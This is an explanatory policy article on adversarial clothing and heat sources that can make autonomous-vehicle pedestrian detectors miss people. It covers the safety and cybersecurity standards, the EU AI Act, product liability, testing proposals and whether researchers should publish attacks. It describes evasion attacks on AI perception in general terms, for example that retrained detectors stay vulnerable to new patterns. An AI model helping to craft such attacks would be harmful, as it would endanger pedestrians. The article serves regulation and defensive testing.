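Manufacturers use several voluntary standards to structure their safety work and produce evidence for regulators. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, such as a detector failing to recognise an unusual pedestrian. Engineers look for conditions that trigger such failures and try to reduce the number of dangerous conditions they do not yet know about. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats.

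Physical evasion attacks fall under the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434. Its risk analysis starts with the harm an attack could cause, traces the steps an attacker would need to take, and rates their feasibility using factors that include time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the target and opportunity. For an adversarial shirt, the equipment is cheap and the opportunity easy to find, but the attacker may need a good copy of the car's detector. Because the possible harm is death, even a modest feasibility rating could justify countermeasures.

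| Case | ISO 21448 | ISO/SAE 21434 |
|---|---|---|
| Road worker in a reflective jacket | Covered | Not covered |
| Pedestrian in an adversarial shirt bought for its looks | Probably covered | Unclear, since nobody intends to attack the car |
| Wearer trying to cause a collision, or a stranger adding a heat source | Excluded if treated as a cybersecurity threat | Fits the purpose, but attacks no component directly |

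The car may make the same error in all three cases. If a manufacturer divides the cases between teams by intent, its safety engineers may leave adversarial patterns to the security team, which may look only for intrusions into the vehicle. Having both teams use the same tests would be more sensible. The safety engineers could treat the pattern as a rare kind of clothing, and the security team could estimate how likely someone is to exploit it.

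ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, supplements the safety standards for vehicle functions that use AI. It covers topics such as training data, robustness and monitoring after release, so a requirement about which clothing the training data should include would fit there. UL 4600 describes what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address. Such a case could combine the results from the other standards in one argument, but UL 4600 does not set a maximum miss rate. A manufacturer could follow all four standards and still decide that adversarial clothing is too rare to test.

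### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". An adversarial shirt fits this description well. The article requires suitable measures but not immunity to every attack.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to cars, because Article 2 exempts high-risk systems in products under certain EU laws from most of the Act. These include the laws on type approval, the official check that a vehicle model must pass before sale. Instead, the Commission must consider requirements such as those in Article 15 when it adopts certain new vehicle rules under those laws. Until it does, a carmaker cannot violate Article 15 by selling a type-approved car whose detector misses someone in an adversarial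 shirt.

Roadside cameras may be treated differently, because the Act's list of high-risk systems includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. A detector that keeps traffic at a red light while someone is on the crossing could well qualify. If so, the Act might protect pedestrians more explicitly from evasion attacks on that detector than from attacks on a car's. The obligations for high-risk systems of this kind were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

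The list also includes surveillance cameras that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Counting people does not by itself make a camera high-risk.

### Who may be liable

No attack of this kind is known to have happened on a public road, so courts have had little opportunity to decide who would have to pay damages. That would depend on the country, on who created the pattern or heat source, and on whether a reasonably designed car would have stopped anyway.

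An attacker who deliberately causes a collision can be charged with ordinary crimes, up to murder, and sued for damages. Hacking laws fit less well because they usually require unauthorised access to a computer or interference with its data. In England and Wales, section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to place something on or over a road if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. That might cover a heat source, but the defence could argue that most people would see no danger in one.

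Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, an injured person claiming against a manufacturer must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider relevant cybersecurity requirements when they decide whether a product was defective. If a defect contributed to the damage, the manufacturer cannot reduce its liability to the victim merely because an attacker also contributed.

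A manufacturer could still argue that a car is not defective just because an extraordinary pattern can fool it. The manufacturer also has a defence if the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Research on adversarial clothing published since 2019 makes that defence hard to use, at least for well-known types of attack.

In the United States, the rules vary by state. Courts often ask whether a safer design was available at reasonable cost. For negligence, they sometimes compare the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, and the size of the loss, L. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

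B < P × L

If a defence costs $50 per car on a million cars, and a death counts as a loss of $10 million, the defence is worth its cost only if the manufacturer can expect it to prevent more than five deaths. With no recorded attacks, a court would have little basis for such an estimate. But the defence might also prevent deaths among people in ordinary clothes, and including them could change the result considerably.

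A robotaxi company chooses where and how fast its cars drive, so it may be negligent if it ignores a known weakness. The safety driver supervising the car can be liable too. After the 2018 crash in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 generally makes the insurer pay first when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, so the victim doesn't have to prove why the detector failed. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or the attacker.

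Someone who knowingly steps in front of a car in an adversarial shirt may lose some or all of their compensation, and staging an accident for money is fraud. A person who wears the shirt for privacy and crosses normally has a much stronger claim, because pedestrians have no general duty to be easy for a computer to detect. Someone who bought the shirt second-hand without knowing what the print does would be even harder to blame. A seller who knows the clothing could endanger its wearer on the road but gives no warning might also face a claim.

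### Proposals for adversarial testing

Gao calls for stricter and more comprehensive standards on how well perception systems withstand attacks. Aaryan and Zhou have proposed testing how the planner responds to unusual heat, as well as testing the detector. Such rules could start from measures of attack success, but these need adapting. Cao and colleagues, for example, leave out images in which the detector finds nobody even without a patch. A regulator would want to count those failures, because pedestrians in ordinary clothes need protection too. Tests of whole cars could use a simpler measure, recording whether the car stops and, if not, how fast it hits the dummy.

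The most obvious objection to repeating the tests with different garments is cost. The pedestrian tests in FMVSS 127 cover 12 combinations of scenario and lighting. At five speeds each, that makes 60 runs, and repeating them with ten garments would add 600. A regulator could reduce the number by choosing the most demanding scenarios and two or three kinds of clothing, but would learn less about the scenarios and clothing left out.

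Manufacturers would also have to pay for changes to the cars, and estimates of these costs can differ enormously. VBOX Automotive's *FMVSS 127 whitepaper*, from another supplier of test equipment, contrasts NHTSA's estimate of $354 million a year for the existing standard with an industry estimate of $63 billion. NHTSA expects that standard to save at least 360 lives a year, according to Harris and colleagues. Nobody could estimate how many lives would be saved by testing for adversarial clothing, which has no known victims. The case for such testing is therefore stronger if the same tests also reveal failures with reflective strips, costumes and other harmless clothes.

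A fixed test would also become less informative over time, because manufacturers who know the test garment can train their detectors to recognise it. The earlier clothing experiments showed that such training protects much less well against clothes designed to defeat the retrained detector. A serious test would therefore need new patterns, preferably computed using the car's own detector. Manufacturers may resist handing over that software, but an approved laboratory could do the work under a confidentiality agreement.

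### Reporting incidents and publishing attacks

US manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. In 2026, NHTSA asked to renew this requirement with fewer reporting obligations, to reduce the burden and focus on safety-critical information. Investigators could rarely identify an evasion attack from a crash report alone, because they also need the car's sensor data and a description of the victim's clothing. Keeping raw data only from just before and after each collision or emergency stop would cost less than storing everything and expose less information about bystanders.

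Near misses would provide earlier warnings. If lidar makes a car brake for someone its camera did not detect, the company could save a record of the event and check whether similar clothing causes the same failure. Companies may be reluctant to share these records because they could damage the company's reputation or help someone sue it. Confidential reporting could reduce this reluctance, but it would leave the public with less evidence for judging the companies.

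Researchers handle disclosure in different ways. Those who developed the thermal camera attacks informed the manufacturers before publishing. Wang and colleagues, who tested traffic-sign attacks on four production cars, promised to release their code and data but did not name the brands. This makes it harder to target the one car on which an attack succeeded every time, but it also leaves that car's owners unaware that they are affected. Researchers could avoid part of this problem by giving the names to the regulator in confidence.

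Researchers who find a software flaw usually give the maker time to release a fix before they publish. This practice works poorly for evasion attacks, because a manufacturer may have to retrain and retest a detector, and the new version may still be vulnerable to a different pattern. One attack may also affect several companies, and the researcher may not know which ones.

Critics of publication can reasonably object that a finished pattern lets people without expertise attempt an attack. Supporters can point out that without publication, manufacturers and regulators would have less reason to act, and outsiders could not check whether a defence works. Researchers can keep much of the benefit without releasing the finished pattern publicly. They can publish the principle, the test conditions and the success rates, and give the pattern and code to manufacturers, regulators and other researchers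 on request. But someone then has to decide who qualifies, and may refuse researchers outside well-known institutions.
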